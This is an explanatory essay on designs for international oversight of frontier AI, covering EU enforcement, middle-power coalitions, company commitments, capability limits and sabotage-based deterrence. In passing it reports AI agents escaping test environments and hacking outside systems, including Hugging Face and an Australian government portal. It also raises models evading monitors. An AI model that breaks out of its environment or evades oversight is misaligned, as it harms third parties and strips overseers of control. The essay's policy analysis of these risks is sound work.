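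Burnham has also put the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law could bind the work Google DeepMind does in London even if no other country signed anything, although Google could move some of that work abroad. If Britain waits for the compact and the compact stalls, it will have neither an international agreement nor a law of its own.

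### Designs for a coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are states with some economic and diplomatic weight but without the leading AI developers. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, an early design that middle powers could in principle have started. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Member states would jointly run one highly secure laboratory to develop advanced AI, share the benefits among themselves and ban such work everywhere else in the world. The ban would not cover narrower AI.

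Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to this. The design depends on the ban, which in turn depends on the countries where the leading developers are based. Without those countries, the consortium would be one more competitor in the race, and a weak one, because its members would have little compute.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, 2025) proposes that a few middle powers first forbid work on superintelligence at home and agree to restrict trade with countries that pursue it. As more states joined, the restrictions would do more economic damage, until even a superpower had reason to stop. But at first, a coalition of five would bear the full cost of its trade restrictions while barely affecting the United States, which could retaliate against each member separately.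 The plan therefore needs founders that already control something the superpowers want. Europe might qualify because of its market and its lithography machines.

### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act is already law and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Providers of models above the Act's compute threshold must normally assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order the provider to fix any problems it finds. If that fails, it can restrict the model or remove it from the market.

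It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of

0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million

A company that thought it was close to a decisive lead might pay that and carry on. Losing a market of about 450 million people would be harder to accept, particularly if other members of the coalition closed theirs as well. If Canada, Australia and Singapore accepted the results of European evaluations, a developer would have to pass only once but would lose all four markets if it failed.

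So far the Commission has combined enforcement with invitations to talk. In September, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would ask the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

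These cases could show how far the law extends. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests in question. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model counts as off the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore train a model in Texas, use it to help design a successor and have no obligations to the Commission for the first model. If the company later sold the successor in Europe, the Commission could ask how it was made, but only after the work was finished. The AI Security Institute's letter concerns this kind of internal use.

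A company can also avoid the rules by not selling in Europe, or its government can bar it from selling there. Since the events of June, European officials have known that an American order can remove a model from their market faster than they could themselves.

### Dutch lithography machines

A shortage of chips would slow the models that companies keep to themselves as well as the ones they sell. The Netherlands could be the most powerful member of the coalition because chip factories depend on the Dutch company ASML. They need its extreme ultraviolet machines to expand their most advanced production, and its parts and engineers to keep their existing machines running.

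The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so the coalition has little left to withhold from Beijing except older equipment and its maintenance. It would gain new leverage only by threatening to cut off the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere that supply American companies. In effect, the Netherlands would be restricting the growth of compute for the United States, its main military ally.

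The United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources for these machines, which ASML makes in San Diego. The Dutch government also joined Pax Silica in mid-2026 to improve its economic security and help the country keep its leading role in the chip industry, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). A threat to stop deliveries would put both goals at risk. Even if the Dutch carried it out, factories would keep producing chips for as long as their existing machines lasted. Stopping deliveries might affect how much compute exists in the 2030s, but it could not stop a training run next spring.

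### Shared testing

Testing needs far less compute than training, so middle powers can do it well. Britain already has one of the leading testing institutes, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The signatories of the Paris Declaration, published on Government.nl, want common evaluations, rapid alerts about serious incidents, and a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and the results of stress tests. A country such as Kenya or Latvia could then use the findings without employing its own specialists in, say, biological weapons.

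Testers' access to a model depends on how its developer releases it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their trained parameters are public, so a coalition could test them thoroughly without Beijing's permission. But it could do little about a bad result except warn people and keep the model out of its own public services, because copies would already be in circulation. Most leading American models run on the developers' own servers. Outsiders can test the version on sale, but they need the company's help to examine its internal workings or anything the company has not released.

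The Paris Declaration goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because its company signatories promised mechanisms to shut down models during training and internal use as well as after release. The promise is voluntary, and each company would decide when to shut a model down. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Bessent represented the United States in the Paris discussions but did not sign.

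A company can also reduce outside access after granting it. When Burnham set out his principles, Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A coalition that relied on goodwill would have no way to stop this. If it made outside access a condition of selling in its markets, it could require more access, at least from companies that wanted to sell there.

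### An institution that others can join

The willing states could also write a charter, hire staff and allow other states to join later. Their body could settle practical questions that governments now discuss only in general terms, such as what counts as a serious incident and who must hear about it within a day. Members could practise inspections on their own data centres. Even if the United States and China trust each other no more in 2029 than they do now, they would have working procedures to copy or a body to join.

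Starting without the largest powers is risky because they rarely like rules they did not write. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a close parallel. Negotiators adopted it in 1982, but the United States refused to sign because it objected to the rules on deep-sea mining, and several other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994, governments rewrote those rules largely to meet these objections. Germany, Japan, Britain, China and Russia then joined. The United States still has not, although it accepts most of the rest of the convention as customary law.

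An AI institution might therefore have to weaken its rules to attract the main compute holders, and might still fail to win over the most important one. In shipping, it helps a great deal if an outsider voluntarily follows most of the rules, but an outsider to an AI coalition could adopt its testing standards for every product it exported and still keep inspectors away from its most capable models.

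## The view that the firms must be bound directly

A handful of companies own the most capable AI models, and the board of any one of them could cancel its next training run. Many governments could sign a treaty without changing any of the companies' training runs. On this view, an agency therefore needs commitments from the companies themselves, whatever their governments sign.

Companies also know things that governments do not. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company sells. An agency that could test only released models would have missed the November model.

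Rules based on compute can miss important models too. The same article quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less. Some of them advanced the frontier. Belfield's proposed law would start at about 10^26 FLOP, so it would not have covered those training runs. A rule that applied to the company would cover all its models, however little compute they took.

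### Four kinds of firm

Developers are not the only companies an agency would have to deal with.

| Kind of firm | Examples | What an agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX | Reports on training, tests and incidents; access to unreleased models |
| Cloud and data-centre owners | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Records of who rents large clusters; refusal of service to developers that break the rules |
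| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei | Sales records; controls built into chips |
| Foundries and equipment makers | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, ASML | Production and delivery records; refusal to supply customers that break the rules |

Anthropic has suggested what a developer's reports might contain. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes measuring how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute among uses. A sudden rise in the share of research done by AI could give early warning of an intelligence explosion.

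An agency could check such figures more easily against other companies' records than against the developer's own. Suppose Nvidia reports selling 50,000 chips to a data-centre owner who declares only 40,000. If the missing 10,000 were H100s, they could do the earlier example's 100-day run, about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without appearing in any developer's report. This check is weaker when one company has several roles in the supply chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains models in them, so an agency would have to rely on Google's own records for much of the chain. TSMC's production records would at least show how many chips Google had received.

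The power to refuse service matters most when a developer rents its compute, because the owner of the data centre can stop a training run by disconnecting the developer. The owner would lose a great deal of revenue, so it would probably disconnect the developer only if the law or a contract required it.

### Law in the firm's home state

A company's home government has courts, police and control over exports. The United States showed how far this power reaches in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cutting off European users. Rasser (2026) recounts the events in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Bessent. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic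 that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days.

No international body could have acted so quickly or with such wide effect. But the order restricted who could use two finished models, which is much easier than controlling what a company trains next. Its legal basis was also doubtful, because the government relied on a 2018 export-control law, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model on an American server is receiving an export. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks.

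Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security risks of frontier models, with clear emergency powers and a way for allies to recognise one another's reviews. An international agency could then set the standards that such national bodies applied. If a company refused to comply, its government could fine it or stop its exports. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would leave its data centres behind, and would still need chips that the United States can prevent Nvidia from exporting. A small developer with few chips could move abroad more easily.

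However, the agency would get only what the home government was willing to demand. The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises, although the White House was considering whether to turn them into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Firms as voting members

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives votes to private groups as well as governments. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference. They vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against their own government. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

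An AI agency could copy this structure, with seats for AI companies and for people whom their products affect, such as workers or users. The companies would contribute technical knowledge and might accept rules more readily if they had helped to write them. But they would also have considerable power to block rules. Suppose they held a quarter of the votes, as employers do in the ILO, and governments held half. To defeat a convention, the companies would need more than a third of all votes. If they voted together, the share of governments they would have to win over is

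(1/3 − 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 1/6

They could therefore block any rule with the support of just over one government in six. Filling the seats would also be hard. In the ILO, national federations represent thousands of employers, but most countries have no frontier developer to send. If each country chose some other technology company, the developers that mattered most would have only a few votes.

Even a company that voted for a rule would not be bound by its vote. ILO conventions bind only the states that ratify them, and those states must then apply them to companies through national law. The ILO does have a useful way to deal with companies that move to avoid its rules. A shipowner can register a ship in a country that has not ratified the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, but inspectors in members' ports can still hold the ship to the same standards as other ships. The equivalent for AI would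 be to apply the agency's rules to any developer that sold its models or rented a data centre in a member state.

### Licences and audits

A licence requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases certain models, while an audit lets it go ahead but requires it to let outsiders examine what it is doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in June 2026 that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. He called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposals included binding audits of frontier models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

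An international agency has no police, so a developer would fear losing its licence only if others acted on the loss. Cloud owners would have to disconnect an unlicensed developer, and Nvidia would have to stop selling to it. If those companies followed the rules everywhere, a developer could not escape by moving to another country. Google could hold out longer than most, because it has its own chips and data centres, but it would eventually need new chips from TSMC. Licensing still depends partly on states, because the governments of the cloud and chip companies would have to make those companies comply, but it does not require the developer's own government to cooperate.

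Auditors need to see more than the documents a company chooses to give them. In September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops at each leading developer. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. An agency's auditors would also need the right to stay if the company wanted them to leave.

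### Agreement among the firms

Companies could also restrain themselves without an agency, but each has a reason to let the others go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 point each. In Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who is sure the others will cooperate will do so too. The companies in the prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for racing, because each would race even if it trusted the other to slow down. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 point would make slowing down the better choice.

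OpenAI has sometimes slowed down alone. It paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Gibson (2026) notes in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei wrote in a personal capacity, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026)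 in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

The four men agreed on a direction but did not set a speed or a starting date. The promise to admit evaluators was the most concrete result. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate. He thought the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors would be the hardest.

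On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

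The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud owners, did not sign in Washington. Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration in November, while Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris. When companies can choose which promises to make, one agreement may fill a gap in another, but nobody is responsible for making sure it does.

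**Limits on capability.** On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An international agency could check compliance, but only states or suppliers could impose a serious penalty.

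The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the one that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity would be 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would limit capability by agreeing to a minimum perplexity.

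OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure on 22 November and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

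Kaplan's main criticism of a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of his argument, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

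A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capabilities of open-weight models at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly to them, because companies that could not improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

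Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they are harder to standardise. An agency could calculate perplexity by running every company's model on the same secret text. To judge whether a model can evade its monitors, the agency would have to design a test that the model did not recognise as a test.

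### Capture, competition law and Chinese firms

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Answering a similar objection, Rasser argues that companies already have too much influence when no proper institution exists. In June, the government acted on one technology company's warning about another, and it is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked the warning. This is a good argument for auditing companies, but a weaker one for giving them votes. An agency could reduce the risk of capture by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

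Competition law is another problem, because rival companies normally may not agree to delay their products or limit what they make, and a good motive may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which is surely true of admitting evaluators or publishing test results. A joint promise to hold back new models is legally riskier. Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the problem because each company would adopt the limits individually, though a court might still find an agreement if they all did so together. A law imposing the limits would be safer, since the companies would be obeying a government rather than agreeing among themselves.

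No Chinese firm joined the White House Accord, the Paris Declaration or the September statements. Amodei admitted that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months in 2025. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after a year. It might last longer if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese developers build largely on American advances. Beijing could bind its own companies without asking them to join a pact, because it has required developers to register public generative AI services since 2023. But someone would still have to persuade Beijing to apply the same limits.

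### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the model's parameters, it would not have known who had downloaded them, and those people could have kept using the model after the June order. They could also have removed its safeguards with some further training.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so ten could store the model, and a few more would provide working memory. The total is still below the 16 that the strict draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Cloud owners could refuse to host a dangerous open-weight model, but they could not stop someone who has a single rack of chips from running it.

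Supporters of open release argue that it lets independent researchers examine models thoroughly and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the risk. For the most dangerous ones, an agency would have to act before publication. It could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and to keep the parameters private if the tests showed it was too dangerous. A company in a state outside the agreement could still publish a similar model, and people in every member state could download it the same day.

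## The view that no new agency should be created

The designs so far all assume that an international body would help if the right states or firms joined it. Some people doubt this, for different reasons. The US government thinks such a body would threaten national sovereignty and slow innovation. Some scholars of international institutions prefer several overlapping bodies to one large one. Some strategists think rival states can restrain each other by threatening sabotage, which requires no institution.

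### The American case

The fullest statement of the US position is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told governments in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that rules for AI should be local because people in different countries have different needs, and he described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

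He also thinks that rules based on speculative risks protect established companies and leave developing countries further behind, and that powers created in the name of safety could end up serving tyrants. He cites nuclear power as a warning because he thinks fear held it back for decades. He accepts that the public needs some protection, but wants to provide it by updating the existing rules for each sector. For example, the medical regulator would have the main responsibility for overseeing a medical AI system.

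The administration has since hardened its language. At the UN Security Council in September, Kratsios said international dialogue must not drift into global governance, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed any "globalist regulation" and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). If he meant this literally, the United States would both stay out of an agency and try to stop it.

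On this view, nobody has to join a regulator. The administration instead wants a commercial club, in which what matters is whose technology a country buys. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered other governments American chips and models, loans to pay for them and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called for "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies at the Pax Silica summit in June.

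Supporters of an agency can answer that local rules cannot protect a country from accidents elsewhere. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Even the strictest AI law in the world would not have given Australia the right to examine the American company's tests beforehand. A treaty that gave it that right, or even a prompt warning, would have strengthened its control over its own affairs. Yoshua Bengio similarly warned the Security Council of a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

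Countries that rely on American technology also give up some sovereignty, because they can lose access to the best software even if they own the data centres it runs on. Four months after Kratsios promised partners independent infrastructure, an American export order cut European users off from two Anthropic models.

Kratsios's objection is strongest against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, under which a Brazilian university might need two foreign inspectors' signatures to train a model. It is much weaker against an agency like the International Civil Aviation Organization, to which the United States belongs. Its standards have real effect, but each member still certifies its own airlines.

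### What the G20 ministers agreed

The administration's main diplomatic success came on 2 September 2026, when ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles. All G20 members, including China and Russia, supported them, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that, under the principles, governments should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

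The published text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such instruction and never mentions AI by name. It lists 24 aims, most of which concern research funding, testing and commercial use. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. They should focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. The ministers also called on members to preserve national sovereignty "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", and supported voluntary cooperation.

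The United States had wanted members to agree not to set up new oversight bodies, while Canada, as Stan reported, signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and safety. In prepared remarks seen by Rozen (2026) of Reuters, Kratsios asked countries to "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, which is slightly stricter than the final wording, "focus". The principles discourage new rules, but they easily allow for an agency. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is surely a novel consideration, and medical or aviation law does little to address it.

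Canada, Germany and Australia, all G20 members, evidently saw no contradiction in signing the call for control of frontier AI less than three weeks later, though it asks states to explore a new institution. China had launched its own AI organisation in July and, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Its endorsement in Chapel Hill is therefore poor evidence that it agrees with Washington about an agency.

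The principles are not binding. The G20's leaders have not yet adopted them and are due to consider them in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 4 December, RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) quoted the Russian envoy Marat Berdyev as saying that the draft summit declaration was well advanced but that members still disagreed on some sections, particularly trade.

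Even at Chapel Hill, not all the companies wanted governments to stay away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged them to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported light regulation there, but three weeks later he joined other company leaders in asking the UN for international controls, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, thinks the United States is ending up with many of Europe's guardrails anyway (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)). If she is right, the two sides may agree more easily on the content of standards than on an institution to issue them.

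### Several institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment argued for several institutions in its 2024 paper. It expected AI to need a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works like this. One body assesses the science, several funds pay for projects, and separate treaties cover greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, while cities and banks run their own programmes.

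The paper gives three reasons why this would suit AI. Governments have to improve their scientific understanding, widen access and restrict military uses at the same time, and no single body is likely to be good at all three. Governments can also choose different members for different tasks. And they can begin with nonbinding declarations, without waiting years for a treaty.

Under this approach, who must join depends on the task. Every state could belong to a scientific body, a few military powers could agree on rules for weapons, and companies could be formal members of a body that writes technical standards. The Carnegie paper accepts that some tasks may need entirely new institutions, so its argument is against a single agency for everything.

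Much of what governments have done since 2024 fits this description, so we can see how well the arrangement works. Suppose an American developer trains a powerful model in Texas, uses it only for its own research and never sells it.

| Arrangement | What it could do about the model |
|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess whatever the company publishes |
| EU's AI Act | Probably nothing unless the company sells the model or its successor in Europe |
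| Paris Declaration | Rely on the company's promises, if it signed |
| White House Accord | Rely on an auditor the company hires, if it signed |
| US–China incident channel | Pass on what the US government chooses to report |

None of the five gives an outsider a clear right to examine the model. The Carnegie paper anticipated such gaps, because a regime complex has no central body to notice what all the institutions have left out. It also warned that governments dissatisfied with one institution could turn to another or start a rival, and it cites cyberspace as an example of this going badly. China's organisation and the American-led Pax Silica already compete for some of the same members. The paper suggests addressing these problems by agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals such as China in at least some forums.

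Advocates of an agency can also cite the climate example. The part of that system with the clearest limits is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member has ratified it, and production of the main chemicals has almost ended. Meanwhile, global greenhouse gas emissions are higher than when governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The comparison makes treaties look somewhat too effective, because industry could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals and has no comparable substitute for advanced AI. But it suggests that loose arrangements are adequate for sharing research or training officials and much less so for imposing limits. A single agency could carry out inspections and impose limits while other bodies did the rest.

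### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), is based on the hope that inspection and limits might be unnecessary if states were already afraid to build the most dangerous systems. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Suppose China discovers that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of the system, they may use it to dominate China, and if they lose control, everyone is in danger, including China. Either way, China has good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. An American government would reason the same way about a Chinese project. If both expect sabotage, neither gains much by trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured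 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning and attacks on the chip supply chain. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities and learn more about one another's projects.

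MAIM does not require any state or company to sign an agreement. Only states that can detect and disable a rival's project have much influence, and for now these are mainly the United States and China. Brazil or Kenya would have even less say than under the draft treaty, and companies would own the projects that states might disable.

Nuclear deterrence threatens an attacker with a terrible punishment, whereas MAIM mostly threatens to take away the prize, so the sabotage has to work much more reliably. Let G be a state's gain if its project succeeds, L its loss if a rival wrecks the project, and p the chance that the rival detects and stops it in time. On average, racing pays if

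(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 2, the threat deters only when p is above 10/12, or about 83%. A rival with an 80% chance of spotting the project and an 80% chance of then disabling it would succeed only 64% of the time, so the state would race. If retaliation would destroy the state's cities and L were 1,000, a 1% chance of it would be enough to deter the state. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why critics focus on whether states could detect a project and whether sabotage would work.

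Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. For example, the share of a company's research done by AI could rise from half to nearly all without any change visible to satellites. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, calls such red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could hold back a rival for long. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know whom to blame and that its ability to retaliate would be uncertain.

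Better defences against hacking and covert sabotage could make matters worse, because if developers learn to protect their projects this way, states will have only missiles left to threaten with. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers that situation dangerously unstable. A government would have to choose between accepting its rival's superintelligence and risking a war, possibly on the basis of a mistaken intelligence report.

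Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had planned for it, so the task is to make those threats as stable as possible. MIRI accepts the premise that states will not remain passive, and its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that governments could improve their ability to monitor and disable rival projects.

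But this answer strengthens the case for an agency. Inspectors can give a government a better view of a rival's project than spies can, and they can show that a suspicious data centre is harmless before anyone attacks it. The threat of sabotage would then be a means of enforcement, as it is in the draft treaty and in the *AI 2040* plan. Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement, so it may still matter if negotiations fail, but it would be a poor reason not to start them.

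### Whether the nuclear comparison fails

Opponents of an agency often say that the IAEA is the wrong model because AI is privately built, general-purpose and easy to copy. Private ownership is the weakest of these objections. Private companies own most of Japan's nuclear reactors, and IAEA inspectors still visit them because Japan's government has accepted inspections. Chemical companies admit international inspectors too. Private ownership does make confidentiality rules harder to negotiate, since an inspector at an AI laboratory might learn something worth billions to a competitor. Officials also depend more on AI companies for expertise than they did on nuclear companies in the 1950s, when governments had built most of the technology.

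The general-purpose objection is partly right. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Most power reactors use 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons typically need about 90%. But no single measurement separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one, and the same model may both write accounting software and help design a virus. Supervising every use of AI would therefore mean supervising most of the economy. An agency could avoid this by dealing only with the largest training runs, which few organisations have enough chips to carry out.

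Copying is the most serious difference. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if someone steals that much, the inspectors' accounts should eventually show that it has gone. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The 800-gigabyte model in the earlier example amounts to 6,400 gigabits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the copy would take

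6,400 ÷ 10 = 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes

An agency therefore could not track finished models the way the IAEA tracks plutonium. It would have to act before or during training, and developers would have to guard their models closely afterwards.
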